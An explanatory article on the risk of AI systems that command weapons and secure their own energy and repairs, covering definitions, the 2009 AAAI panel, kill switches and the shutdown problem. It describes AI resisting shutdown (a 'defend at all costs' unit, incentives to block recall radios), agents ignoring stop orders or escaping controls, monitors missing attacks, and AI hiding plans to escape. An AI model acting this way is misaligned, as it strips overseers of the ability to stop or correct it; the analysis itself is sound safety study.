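# AI control of weapons, energy and maintenance: the risk, and how near current systems come to it

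## What is the worry about armed machines that can sustain themselves?

Armed machines are weapons that move, aim or fire partly under software control, such as drones, robot boats and gun turrets with cameras. People can stop one by commanding it to stand down, by withholding its supplies (fuel, electricity, ammunition, spare parts and mechanics' labour), or by destroying or disabling it with superior force. The worry is that people might be unable to stop an artificial intelligence (AI) system that commanded weapons and secured its own energy and upkeep if it also stopped obeying commands, or obeyed only the wrong person. It could use its weapons to resist force, and cutting off supplies would achieve nothing.

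A command can stop a machine within seconds, but only if the link works and the software obeys. Withholding supplies is slower but requires neither, since a drone that has stopped responding to its operator still comes down when its battery runs out. Force works only if people have enough of it in the right place. Much of the safety of today's drones comes from their need for supplies, which is easy to overlook because batteries and fuel tanks run down without anyone doing anything.

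### The terms

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. A weapon can be autonomous without any AI. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations called the anti-personnel mine autonomous "in the sense that it explodes when someone steps on it", in Gulf News' *Can humans stay in control as AI transforms modern warfare?* (2026). Newer weapons can also pick out a target that nobody specified beforehand and adapt to their surroundings. Many military drones are not autonomous, because a remote pilot makes every decision about force.

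The US Department of Defense defines the term in nearly the same way in its Directive 3000.09. The full wording, reproduced in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), includes weapons that an operator can override, as long as they can select and engage targets without further input. The Congressional Research Service (2026) explained that the definition depends on the operator's role and hardly at all on how sophisticated the technology is, and that international forums have no agreed definition. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* complained that people routinely confuse the neighbouring categories. The US definition may change, because a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington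 think tank CSIS, argued that the revision would matter only if it updated this definition.

Military writers describe the human's position relative to "the loop", the cycle of finding a target, deciding to attack it and attacking.

- A human *in the loop* must approve each attack, as a bank customer confirms each payment on a phone before the money moves.
- A human *on the loop* can only interrupt, like a driver on cruise control with a foot near the brake.
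- A human *out of the loop* has no part in the attack after activation. A car's airbag works this way, since no driver could approve it in time.

A weapon with a person in the loop is not an autonomous weapon system by definition, but one with a person on the loop or out of the loop is. These labels describe who may act, but not whether the operator exercises real judgement. De Roucy-Rochegonde asked what kind of supervision would ensure that operators do so rather than rubber-stamp the machine's recommendations. A person's position can also change during a mission. If a supervisor on the loop loses the radio link, they are out of the loop until it returns, regardless of their official role.

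Energy autonomy is the ability of a machine or force to obtain power without people supplying it. A solar garden light has it, but a robot vacuum cleaner that drives itself back to its dock does not, because the household still supplies the electricity.

Self-maintenance is the ability of a machine or group of machines to repair itself and replace worn parts without people. Living bodies do this when a cut heals, but household machines do almost none of it. A robot vacuum cleaner may empty its own dustbin, but someone has to buy and fit a new brush. Many machines can sense a low battery or a hot motor, which is a first step but far short of being able to replace the motor.

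Unsupported endurance is how long a machine or force keeps working after people stop supplying and repairing it. A freezer in a power cut has an unsupported endurance of a day or so if its door stays shut. Most machines are limited by energy or wear, whichever stops them first. A solar garden light recharges every day but still fails after some years, when its battery no longer holds a charge. A weapon is also limited by its ammunition.

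A mine needs no fuel or servicing and can stay lethal for decades. Nobody can recall an ordinary mine by radio or disable it by cutting off supplies, so two of the three ways to stop a weapon already fail against it. People can still clear mines, with some difficulty, because a mine cannot move, fires only once and does not lay more mines.

### Machine, force and industry

Claims that a machine "sustains itself" are hard to assess without knowing the scale of the system they refer to. A delivery van alone, for example, runs until its tank is empty. A delivery company with its own garage, fuel pump and spare parts can keep a fleet of vans on the road for weeks or months without outside help. But the company still depends on refineries, steelworks, tyre factories and power stations, and without them it eventually runs out of fuel and parts.

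Armed machines can be independent of people at the machine level (one vehicle), the force level (a fleet with its bases and depots) or the industry level (the mines, factories and power plants behind both). Independence at one level does not guarantee independence at the next. A solar-powered drone has energy autonomy at the machine level, but its solar cells, motors and chips come from factories where people work. An automated base could recharge and rearm a hundred drones and still depend on deliveries of batteries. The dependence would end only at the industry level. A system independent at that level would meet the researcher Ajeya Cotra's definition of self-sufficient AI, which is AI systems with enough physical infrastructure to survive and copy themselves indefinitely if all humans died.

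The levels also differ in how long people would have to wait for rogue machines to stop. A machine that depends on a human-run depot would stop within hours or days, but a force that depends on human-run factories could take far longer, and it would be armed in the meantime.

### The summer of 2009

An early discussion of self-supplying machines alongside armed ones is usually traced to a 2009 meeting of AI researchers. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, had set up a panel on long-term AI futures, which met at Asilomar, California, on 21 and 22 February. AAAI lists nineteen attendees. The panel's brief included concerns about "loss of human control of computer-based intelligences". According to later summaries, which rest on a front-page New York Times story from that July, participants noted that some machines could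 already find power sources on their own and that some could independently choose targets to attack.

The panel's own interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, by its co-chairs Horvitz and Selman (2009), is much less alarming and does not mention robots finding their own power. It mentions weapons once, where the subgroup on ethics and law names "the targeting of weapons" beside medical therapy as a high-stakes decision that people might one day give to machines. The panel was sceptical overall about an "intelligence explosion", in which computers design ever more intelligent computers, and about any large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems. The subgroup that dealt with the subject suggested telling the public how unlikely such outcomes were, though it also wanted more research on verifying the behaviour of complex systems.

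The interim report condenses months of email, telephone calls and a two-day meeting, so participants may well have said more about robots than the chairs wrote down. But it does not support the idea that the panel warned of self-sustaining weapons. The panellists also held differing views. *The Singularity* (2009), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, reports that David McAllester, who chaired the subgroup on control, told a colleague that computers could out-think humans within a couple of decades and would certainly do so eventually. The same post compares the Times story to bad science fiction. In a later talk, *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman recalled a general feeling in 2009 that the subject needed careful study but no urgent action. Five years on, he said, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds, mainly because machine perception had started to work.

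The press did connect the two ideas that summer. In June, Popular Science (2009) wrote that "there has always been one brake on full robot autonomy: power", and gave the battery of a Roomba vacuum cleaner and the fuel of a Predator military drone as examples. The article was prompted by PR2, a Willow Garage robot that could cross an office building, find an electrical outlet and plug itself in. "Now they can escape and fend for themselves," one of the scientists joked. PR2 could do less than the joke implies. Its office had no stairs or round doorknobs, its engineers had programmed it to pass by locked doors, and its electricity came from the public grid.

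In July, attention turned to the Energetically Autonomous Tactical Robot (EATR), a design for a vehicle that would collect wood, grass and leaves with a robotic arm and burn them to generate electricity. The Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) sponsored it. Some news outlets reported that it might also use corpses as fuel, and Scientific American's *Biomass-Fueled Robot to Chow Down On Veggies, Not People, Makers Insist* described how the two companies behind it had to assure the public that it would burn only plants.

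EATR matters here mainly because the proposal combined energy autonomy with weapons, though its diet got more attention. *EATR*, an overview by the robot's builder, Robotic Technology, Inc., gives its purpose as long military missions without refuelling by people, such as patrolling remote borders or searching for underground bunkers. CTSM, a University of Maryland centre that worked on the prototype, included weapons in its list of ways the robot could support combat units, along with carrying backpacks and evacuating casualties. The builders planned a modest demonstration. The robot had to tell plant matter from rocks and metal, feed it into the engine and make enough electricity for its own sensors, computers and arm. The engine would not drive the wheels in the demonstration, and the overview doesn't provide for self-repair. Even a finished EATR would have had little self-sufficiency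 beyond energy autonomy at the machine level.

### A different concern from the legal and moral one

Most public argument about autonomous weapons concerns the laws of war, accountability and human dignity, rather than machines' ability to sustain themselves. International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, requires armed forces to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate civilian harm and take feasible precautions. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has warned that these rules are hard to follow with autonomous weapons because the weapons' effects are hard to predict and limit (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). The UN human rights office doubts that machines can make the complex assessments the law requires, and has warned that it may be unclear who is accountable when a machine kills unlawfully. Others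 object on grounds of dignity, holding that no person should die because a sensor reading matched a profile, even if the machine makes fewer mistakes than a soldier would. In August 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and ICRC president Mirjana Spoljaric took a similar position, calling the autonomous targeting of humans by machines a "moral red line" (Gulf News).

The legal and moral objections apply in full to a drone that flies for ten minutes, kills the wrong person and runs out of battery. Its short endurance does not settle who is to blame. Conversely, a force of machines could attack only enemy tanks, never harm a civilian and have a named commander who accepts legal responsibility. It would meet most of the legal objections, but it would still be alarming if nobody could stop it. The UN talks in Geneva ended in November 2026 with a two-year mandate to develop an instrument.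 The ICRC's demands at the talks follow the legal and moral case. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), they would ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people directly. Neither ban depends on how long a weapon can run without people.

The two concerns overlap in one respect. A person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where. That uncertainty grows the longer the weapon stays active, so long endurance also makes the legal problem worse.

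### Malfunction, misalignment and abuse

A self-sustaining weapon is dangerous only if it does something people need to stop, which could happen because it malfunctions, is misaligned or is misused by people.

A weapon can malfunction without advanced AI. The 2012 version of Directive 3000.09, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, lists human error, degraded communications, software coding errors and enemy cyber attacks among the causes of failures that could lead weapons to engage targets unintentionally. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, said in 2026 that the most advanced AI systems were not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons. If a weapon fails in this way, the accident can last no longer than the weapon can run without outside support.

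Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or operators intend. A misaligned system can have no broken parts and may apply all its competence to the wrong goal. The 2009 panel mostly discounted this possibility, and it is the most disputed of the three.

When a person abuses an armed machine, the machine works as designed and obeys its orders, and the danger comes from the person giving them. Horvitz and Selman recorded the panel's discussion of people, organisations and hostile governments using AI for malevolent purposes, though the example they described in detail was malicious software. The UN human rights office has since warned that, without a ban, autonomous weapons that target people could become increasingly accessible to armed groups and criminal organisations. Only the owner could stop such a weapon by command, so everyone else would have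 to rely on cutting off its supplies or on superior force.

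## Why would weapons and self-supply together be worse than either alone?

People can still stop a system that has only weapons or only self-supply, although it may take them longer or cost more. The argument that the combination is worse has five premises:

1. People can stop an armed system only by command, by withholding its supplies or by force.
2. Commands can fail, whether through malfunction, misalignment or abuse.
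3. Withholding supplies does nothing to a system that gets its own energy and carries out its own repairs.
4. Force fails against a system with enough weapons to defeat or deter its attackers.
5. An armed system that nobody can stop could do severe harm.

If all five are true, a system with both weapons and self-supply could do severe harm once commands fail, and nobody could end it. Most of the doubt is about how well armed and self-sufficient a system would have to be. Whether it has enough weapons depends on who is attacking it, and a machine that gets its own energy today may still need a new motor next month. The list of ways to stop it is also slightly incomplete, since people might trick the system or bargain with it, but nobody could count on either because both depend on how the system responds.

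### The four cases

Most machines have neither weapons nor self-supply. When a delivery robot goes wrong, its owner can pick it up or leave it uncharged, and it can do little damage in the meantime.

An armed machine that relies on people for supplies is more dangerous than an unarmed one, but only until its supplies run out. Suppose a group of armed drones stops responding to commands. Soldiers could take cover until the batteries ran out instead of risking their lives by attacking. The total harm is roughly the harm the machines do per hour multiplied by the hours they keep going. Short endurance therefore protects people fairly well against drones with rifles, but hardly at all against nuclear missiles, which do their damage within an hour. Waiting also works only if nobody resupplies the machines. Armed machines could capture a fuel depot or threaten its workers until they supplied them,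 so a system that starts with only weapons might later gain control of its supplies.

A system with self-supply but no weapons can keep running, but it cannot defend itself by force. If a solar-powered weather buoy drifts into a shipping lane and stops responding to commands, it won't run out of power, but a crew can tow it away at any time. Some unarmed things, such as weeds, are still very hard to remove because they spread. Software that copied itself onto stolen computers could be hard to remove for the same reason.

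The combined danger of weapons and self-supply could be greater than the sum of the two because each supports the other. A machine force's weapons would guard its solar panels and workshops, which would keep the weapons working. An opponent that could not defeat the force might also be unable to outlast it, just as a medieval army could not starve out a castle with a well and enough farmland inside its walls.

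The castle comparison also shows a weakness in the argument, which is that a force that supplies itself has more to defend than one that returns to somebody else's base. Its solar panels, workshops and stores of parts take up ground, and most of them cannot move. An air force could bomb the panels from a long way off. The premise about force is therefore false for a few hundred armed robots facing a national army. It becomes plausible if the system commands a large share of a country's weapons, or if it can threaten to strike cities in retaliation for any attack.

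### "We can always switch it off"

Many people reply that we could switch such a system off. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell quotes Alan Turing, a founder of computing, who imagined keeping thinking machines subservient "by turning off the power at strategic moments". Russell adds that Turing did not put much faith in this idea.

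Later sceptics had more confidence in the off switch. Michael Shermer quotes two of them in Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet* (2017). Alan Winfield, a professor of electrical engineering in Bristol, wrote in 2014 that trouble would require a chain of events. People would have to build an AI equal to a human, and that AI would have to understand its own workings fully, improve itself into a superintelligence and start to consume resources. People would then have to fail to pull the plug. Winfield called the risk improbable, though not impossible. Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google, asked, "Don't you think humans would notice this happening?" and suggested that they would turn the computers off.

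Shermer argues that a break anywhere in the chain prevents the disaster. To illustrate with invented numbers, if each of Winfield's five steps had an even chance of happening, independently of the others, all five would happen about 3 times in 100 (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 0.03). But the last step depends on the others. If the first four have happened, the people trying to switch the system off face a superintelligence, and their chance of failing could be well above half. Winfield also describes only one possible chain. An armed system could get out of control through a software fault or a malicious owner, without any superintelligence.

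Russell argues that a superintelligent system would have foreseen being switched off and taken steps to prevent it, because it cannot achieve its objective while it is off. He compares switching it off to beating AlphaGo, the champion Go-playing program, "just by putting stones on the right squares", a plan that is easy to state but useless against a much better player. But a program that plays Go brilliantly still stops when someone cuts its power. To keep running, a system needs something that actually stops people from shutting it down, and Russell doesn't say in this comparison what that would be. Weapons or an independent power source could serve that purpose.

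*Can we just pull the plug?*, a page on the companion site to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes why an AI could be hard to shut down even without weapons. The most powerful AI systems run in corporate data centres, and companies are reluctant to turn off something that earns them money. A smarter-than-human system would also have reason to hide its plans until it could escape. By the time its operators noticed, it might be running on stolen computers or in a hostile state's data centre.

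Events in 2026 give some support to each side. In March, Fortune (2026) described how Summer Yue, whose job at Meta is to make sure AI agents behave as intended, watched her own agent delete her emails in bulk. It continued despite her repeated instructions to stop, until she cut it off. This is a small example of cutting off an agent successfully after commands had failed.

Noticing a problem has proved harder than Schmidt's question implies. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that OpenAI rebuilt its response system after some of its agents escaped their controls and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. The company says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, which suggests its earlier arrangements did not. Responders must now pause the activity unless they identify the alert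 as a false alarm within 30 minutes. Anthropic tested its own monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, running each ten times. The monitoring missed 20 of the attacks in all ten trials and caught only 8 every time.

Even after people notice, they have to decide how to respond. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes an exercise, run four times at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, in which participants played senior national security officials during a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They had to work out what the attack meant for the country before they could recommend a response. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), also from RAND, examines three options a government might use against a rogue AI that had already spread around the world: a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, which can disable electronics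 over a wide area; a shutdown of the global internet; and specialised AI tools built to fight the rogue system. The first two would also disrupt hospitals, banks and everyone else who relies on the same electronics and networks.

If the software controlling a fleet of armed machines runs in a data centre, computing power is one more supply that people can withhold. Some of the newer safeguards work this way. Axios describes a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft that blocks the credentials an AI agent needs for its work, and a 2024 proposal from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, for chips that run only with a valid licence. Cutting off the data centre could leave a thousand drones without direction, but software on board the drones would keep running until the drones themselves stopped.

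### Six properties that make a system hard to unplug

Officials at the British Foreign Office asked the AI researcher Oliver Sourbut whether people could just unplug an AI that became too dangerous. In response, he examined what could make unplugging it hard, leaving aside whether it would resist. He identified six properties, to which weapons, energy and repair contribute very unevenly.

- **Speed.** The system gains power faster than people can react. Weapons contribute if people hand over an existing arsenal, because the system's power then jumps overnight. Energy and repair work too slowly to matter here.
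- **Imperceptibility.** People do not notice that the system is gaining power, or that it is heading for harm. Weapons and self-supply mostly make this less likely, since solar fields and workshops are easy to see from the air. Self-supply does remove one clue, which is a sudden rise in orders for fuel and parts.
- **Redundancy.** No single failure stops the system. Energy contributes a great deal if every machine has its own source, because then there is no one cable to cut. Repair helps by returning damaged machines to service.
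- **Dependence.** People would suffer if they switched the system off. Weapons contribute if a country relies on them for its defence, and a power plant does if it also supplies homes.
- **Defence.** The system can protect itself or deter anyone who tries to disable it. Weapons do this directly. Sourbut also counts hacking, propaganda and legal protection.
- **Expansion.** The system copies itself or grows. Repair leads to expansion only if the workshop can build whole machines and has the energy and materials to do so.

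Sourbut treated repair as a side issue because it has little to do with literally unplugging a system. Repair matters much more when people try to stop a system by waiting for it to fail or wearing it down, and they may have no quicker option if the system is armed.

He also thought that enough of any one property could make a system very hard to unplug. He expected dependence to cause the first problems, partly because people might become emotionally attached to AI systems. A government at war could also be unable to switch off its drones because the enemy would then break through. The drones would not need to supply themselves, because the government would keep supplying them.

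### An invented fleet

A hypothetical fleet of 1,000 identical armed machines gives a rough idea of how much self-supply extends a force's life. Each machine runs for an average of 200 hours between failures, and a failed machine stays out of action until a person or a machine repairs it.

Suppose first that the machines have unlimited energy but no repair, and run continuously. If the risk of failure is the same in every hour, the number still working after *t* hours is

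$$N(t) = N_0 \, e^{-t/M}$$

where $N_0$ is the starting number (1,000) and $M$ is the mean time between failures (200 hours). Thirty days is 720 hours, so the number left is $1{,}000 \times e^{-3.6}$, or about 27. Half the fleet has gone after about 139 hours, which is less than six days. The formula ignores ageing, so a real fleet whose machines wear out as they get older could shrink faster towards the end.

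Now add a repair workshop that takes an average of $R$ = 20 hours to return a machine to service. In the long run, the share of machines that work at any moment is

$$A = \frac{M}{M+R} = \frac{200}{220} \approx 0.909$$

which is about 909 machines. Repair on this scale is a big operation. About 4.5 machines fail every hour (909 ÷ 200), and each spends 20 hours in the workshop, so the workshop must handle about 91 at once.

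It also uses up parts. If each repair takes one part and the fleet starts with $S$ = 1,000 spares, the stock lasts for

$$T = \frac{S \times M}{909} = \frac{1{,}000 \times 200}{909} \approx 220 \text{ hours}$$

or a little over nine days. After that the fleet shrinks as if it had no workshop, and by day 30 only about 80 machines still work. To keep 909 going for the whole month, the fleet would need about 3,300 parts.

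Finally, suppose the machines have the workshop and the spare parts but cannot recharge their batteries, which last half an hour. Only two or three machines would have broken down by the time they all ran out of power, so the workshop and the parts would make almost no difference.

How long a fleet can fight depends on its scarcest supply. Solar charging would extend this fleet's time at nearly full strength from half an hour to about nine days, after which parts would become the scarcest supply. More parts would help until the machines ran out of ammunition. They could then still move but not fight, so people could stop them by force again. Keeping up every supply indefinitely would take factories, so at the force level self-supply usually means that people would have to wait longer, but not forever, before they could stop the machines.

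The wait in days can be much longer than these figures, because machines do not have to run all the time. A machine that flies for half an hour and then charges for two hours runs for only a fifth of the day. If it wears out only while running, it takes 150 days to reach the 720 running hours in the first calculation. A machine that lies still until someone comes near, as a mine does, could last even longer.

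### Could such machines kill on a global scale?

The premise about severe harm is easiest to test in its most extreme form, that armed machines could kill everyone. In *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?*, Alexey Turchin estimated the cost of doing this with drones, using prices from about 2018. He rounded the world's population up to ten billion and assumed that each drone would destroy itself in killing one person, so ten billion drones would be needed. Small drones with cameras cost about 30 dollars each, for a total of about 300 billion dollars, excluding the cost of arming and transporting them.

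Turchin thought a superpower might pay at most 100 billion dollars for such a weapon, so each drone would have to cost 10 dollars or less. He considered this achievable, and estimated that making a thousand times as many drones would cut the cost of each one to a seventh, or a little over a dollar.

Distance was a harder problem. A small drone's battery lasted about ten minutes, enough for one or two kilometres, so something would have to carry the drones close to their victims. A billion drones of 100 grams each weigh 100,000 tonnes, and only large cargo ships could deliver them. Small fuel engines might give a range of about 1,000 kilometres. Drones with solar cells could recharge themselves, but they would spend most of their time resting and cover perhaps 10 kilometres a day. They would need several years to cross a continent and could not cross oceans, so people on remote islands would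 have a chance to survive.

Turchin concluded that drones would have to work independently for days to years to be a serious threat. He noted that smartphones can run for years with regular charging but, unlike drones, have no rotors or motors to wear out. The invented fleet has the same problem on a much smaller scale. His list of possible future weapons includes a self-sufficient swarm with its own repair and resupply drones, but his only current example was the Pentagon's research on drone swarms. So even in his analysis, weapons would also need long endurance to come close to global killing.

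He judged the chance of human extinction by drone swarms to be about 1 percent, without calculating it from the cost figures. Extinction this way would require human-level AI to arrive late compared with simpler AI and cheap manufacturing, drones to become very cheap, defences to lag behind, and the great powers to build swarms able to kill civilians. He thought it much more likely that drones would contribute to a collapse of civilisation during a world war, alongside nuclear and biological weapons.

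His cost estimate is low because he assumes that almost every drone finds and kills someone. If only one in ten did, the attacker would need 100 billion drones, costing a trillion dollars at 10 dollars each. The scenario does not require Winfield's superintelligence, though. Turchin argued that very simple software could turn an existing large robotic army against everyone. He wrote the program as a three-instruction loop: find a human, kill the human, repeat. A hacker or a mistaken order could set it off.

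Vermeer and two RAND colleagues asked whether an AI could kill everyone, whatever its reasons for trying. As he explained in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Scientific American, 2025), they concluded that it would need to have extinction as an objective, control the physical systems that create the threat, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and carry on without human support. Control of physical systems and survival without people are close to the combination of weapons and self-supply, although the physical systems could be chemical plants instead of drones.

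RAND's researchers estimated that even using all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads would probably leave survivors who could rebuild. An AI trying to cause human extinction would therefore have to keep acting after society had begun to collapse, when it no longer had human suppliers. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replied that an AI would not need to act quickly, since people who had lost control would probably never regain it. That is plausible for a system that can survive without people, but one that relied on a stock of spare parts would have to finish before they ran out.

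Extinction by armed machines alone therefore looks unlikely, though there is no good basis for a precise probability. But the argument about weapons and self-supply does not depend on extinction, because a force that held one city against its own country's army for a month would already have done severe harm.

### Is the combination necessary, or enough?

The combination of weapons and self-supply is neither necessary nor sufficient for catastrophe. It isn't necessary because other routes exist. Vermeer's team thought that a combination of engineered pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone, and that a few hundred million tonnes of the most powerful greenhouse gases could make the Earth uninhabitable. Neither requires an army of robots. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that a single brief action can have lasting consequences, and that a system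 with little autonomy can still help a person who wants to do harm. Someone who launches nuclear missiles does not need machines that can repair themselves.

Having both weapons and self-supply doesn't necessarily make a system impossible to stop. A remote radar station with solar panels, a repair robot and an automatic gun would have weapons and some self-supply, but its commander could still stop it if it stood down whenever ordered to. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly note that a long-running AI system may operate for years under tight constraints. A small force with both properties could also lose to an ordinary army within a day.

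Weapons and self-supply together could be a major cause of disaster without being necessary or sufficient for it, as smoking is for lung cancer. The comparison is imperfect, because doctors have millions of smokers to study and nobody has seen a rogue armed force that supplies itself. The concern about the combination rests on reasoning about what people could do after a command failed, so its strength depends on how likely such a failure is. If a fleet always stood down when told to, its solar panels would add little danger for the people who command it, though they would still matter a great deal for everyone else.

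## Why might an AI system keep fighting when people want it to stop?

An armed AI system might carry on after an order to stop because of a malfunction, such as a dead radio, or because of misalignment, if staying active serves its objective better than stopping. The remedies differ. Sturdier radios and more testing reduce malfunctions, but a misaligned system with a sturdier radio still disobeys. (Abuse by people is a separate danger.)

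*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to tell malfunction from misalignment. It defines control as the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them, which takes a repeating loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. The people in control must also be able to change the goal, and the goals of any subsystems must agree well enough with theirs. A recall order is meant to change a machine's goal partway through a mission. It can fail through malfunction, when the loop breaks somewhere between the commander and the motors, or through misalignment, when the order arrives intact but the machine's existing goal outweighs it. The paper adds that people can lose control at a lower level and keep it at a higher one, so an army that cannot recall one drone can still control the war as a whole.

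### Malfunction

Colijn and Podar (2025) point out in *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* that the promised precision of these weapons depends on software that recognizes targets by sorting sensor data into categories. The sorting becomes less accurate as conditions move away from the examples the software learned from, for instance when an army changes its uniforms. Attacking the wrong target isn't in itself disobedience, but software that mistakes soldiers walking home after a ceasefire for advancing troops will keep fighting after the war has ended. The longer a machine runs without people, the more out of date its software can become.

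A recall also needs a working link. Designers have to decide in advance whether a machine will land, fly home or continue when it loses contact. Landing is safest for bystanders, but it lets an enemy ground the whole fleet by jamming it. Continuing makes the weapon resistant to jamming, but it also means operators can't recall it while the link is down. Drones with terminal guidance, onboard software that steers the last stretch to the target, often finish an attack after losing the link, as their designers intended.

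If the order does arrive, the software must decide whether it is genuine. An enemy can easily switch off a weapon that obeys any stop message, but a stricter weapon may reject an order from its own commander. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) measured this trade-off in language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, working on computing tasks. Each of seven models was given 32 fake stop requests hidden in the data it read. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrongly stopped for 26 of them and Qwen 3.8 27B for none. When the request was genuine, Gemini failed to stop in 4 percent of tests and Qwen in 47.5 percent. Letting the models check a digital signature cut those failures to 1.1 and 11.7 percent. A military would presumably sign its recall orders too, but stopping the weapon would then depend on the signing keys and the checking software as well as the radio.

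Groups of machines can fail in ways that a single machine cannot. Suppose each drone in a swarm treats a neighbour's gunfire as a sign of the enemy, and each burst of fire sets off *r* further bursts on average. If *r* is below 1, a single false alarm leads to an average total of

$$\frac{1}{1-r}$$

bursts, which is 2 when *r* is 0.5 and 10 when it is 0.9. If *r* is above 1, the firing can go on until the ammunition runs out, although every drone has followed its rule correctly.

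Recalling a swarm is also harder than recalling one machine. If each of 1,000 drones independently has a 99.9 percent chance of responding to a recall order, the chance that all of them stop is about 37 percent (0.999^1,000). Repeating the order helps if the failures are random, but not if the remaining drones share a software fault.

### An order to defend "at all costs"

A system can be misaligned without a fault of this kind. In one of Colijn and Podar's invented examples, a system is assigned to reduce enemy presence, measured by how much gunfire it detects. It attacks building sites and firework displays because silencing them also improves the measurement. Its objective is wrong from the start, but it has no reason to resist a recall unless it can foresee how the recall would affect that measurement.

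Another of their scenarios includes that foresight. An autonomous unit has the objective to "defend at all costs". The situation calms down and its commanders try to recall it, but the unit treats the recall as contrary to its objective and carries on. Colijn and Podar do not claim that any real weapon has done this. The reasoning behind the scenario has five steps:

1. The unit's objective is that its position must not fall.
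2. It can compare the likely results of its options.
3. It predicts that the position is more likely to fall if it withdraws.
4. Nothing in its objective gives the recall enough weight to make up the difference.
5. It therefore stays.

Staying active is an instrumental goal here, meaning one sought because it helps with almost any other goal. A unit ordered to escort convoys or count tanks would have the same reason to stay switched on. It would also have reason to keep its batteries charged and its weapons loaded, which links misalignment to self-supply.

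An obvious remedy, making the recall count for more in step 4, is difficult to apply, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the unit scores 100 points if the position holds. The position is 95 percent likely to hold if the unit stays and 60 percent likely if it withdraws. The table gives the unit's expected score under four schemes.

| What the designers add | No recall arrives | Recalled, withdraws | Recalled, stays |
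|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 95 | 60 | 95 |
| 50-point penalty for disobeying | 95 | 60 | 45 |
| 50-point bonus for obeying | 95 | 110 | 95 |
| 35-point bonus and 50-point penalty | 95 | 95 | 45 |

The unit ignores the recall if nothing is added. The penalty makes it withdraw, but it would score higher if the order never reached it, so it has a reason to block its own radio. The bonus also makes it withdraw, but gives it a reason to provoke its commanders into recalling it. Only the last scheme gives it no reason to block or provoke a recall. To use that scheme, the designers would have to work out the right bonus for every situation the unit might meet, because 35 is right only for this one.

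AI researchers call this the stop-button problem. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, traces it to Nate Soares and colleagues, who in 2015 wanted systems that would tolerate being switched off, not deceive their programmers, and repair their own broken safety measures. The repair requirement matters most for a machine that maintains itself. Even under the last scheme in the table, the unit gains nothing by repairing a broken recall receiver, so it would repair its gun before the receiver.

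Weapons pose a further difficulty, mostly absent from office software, because armies want a combat machine to resist the enemy's attempts to stop it. Designers would have to train it to take cover, resist jamming and reject false orders, but also to stop doing all of this as soon as it receives a genuine recall order.

One proposed solution is to make a system indifferent to how long it runs. As Thorstad recounts, Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained simple agents to collect coins in a small grid, where an agent could prolong the game by moving onto a particular square. The trained agents chose short and long games about equally often, and in either case they collected nearly as many coins as the game's length allowed. Thorstad objects that such an agent passes up a longer game even when it offers far more coins. A combat unit trained this way would have a similar flaw, since it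 would do little to stop the enemy from ending its mission early.

### What the theorems assume

Philosophers and computer scientists have tried to prove that capable systems will tend to resist shutdown. Elliott Thornley (2024) considered an agent that can leave a shutdown button alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or press it. If the agent leaves the button alone, someone presses it with probability *g*. Prevention lowers that probability to *f*. Let *U* be the value the agent expects if it keeps running and *P* the value if it is off. In the simplest version, the gain from prevention is

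$$\big[(1-f)U + fP\big] - \big[(1-g)U + gP\big] = (g-f)(U-P)$$

which is positive whenever the agent expects to do better by running. For the unit with no bonus or penalty, *U* is 95 and *P* is 60. If it can cut the chance of an effective recall from 50 to 10 percent, it gains 0.4 × 35 = 14 points.

Thornley's theorem reaches the same conclusion from six assumptions, without using exact values. Five require the agent to be consistent. Its preferences do not depend on which other options are available, and they do not form a cycle, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. It prefers higher chances of better outcomes, is indifferent to shifts of probability between equally good outcomes, and plans by predicting its own later choices. The sixth assumption is that the agent cares only about what happens after it tampers with the button, not about the tampering itself.

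Thorstad disputes how much this proves about an agent that has been asked to stop. His dog would rather eat something disgusting off the pavement than leave it, but drops it when told to. People who urgently want a machine to stop have also probably noticed something wrong, so their request carries information. An agent that cares about human preferences would take that into account, and would mind disobeying, contrary to the sixth assumption. The objection is fair, but it relies on the agent already caring about what people want. If the unit's objective covers only the position, learning that its commanders are worried gives it no reason to stop.

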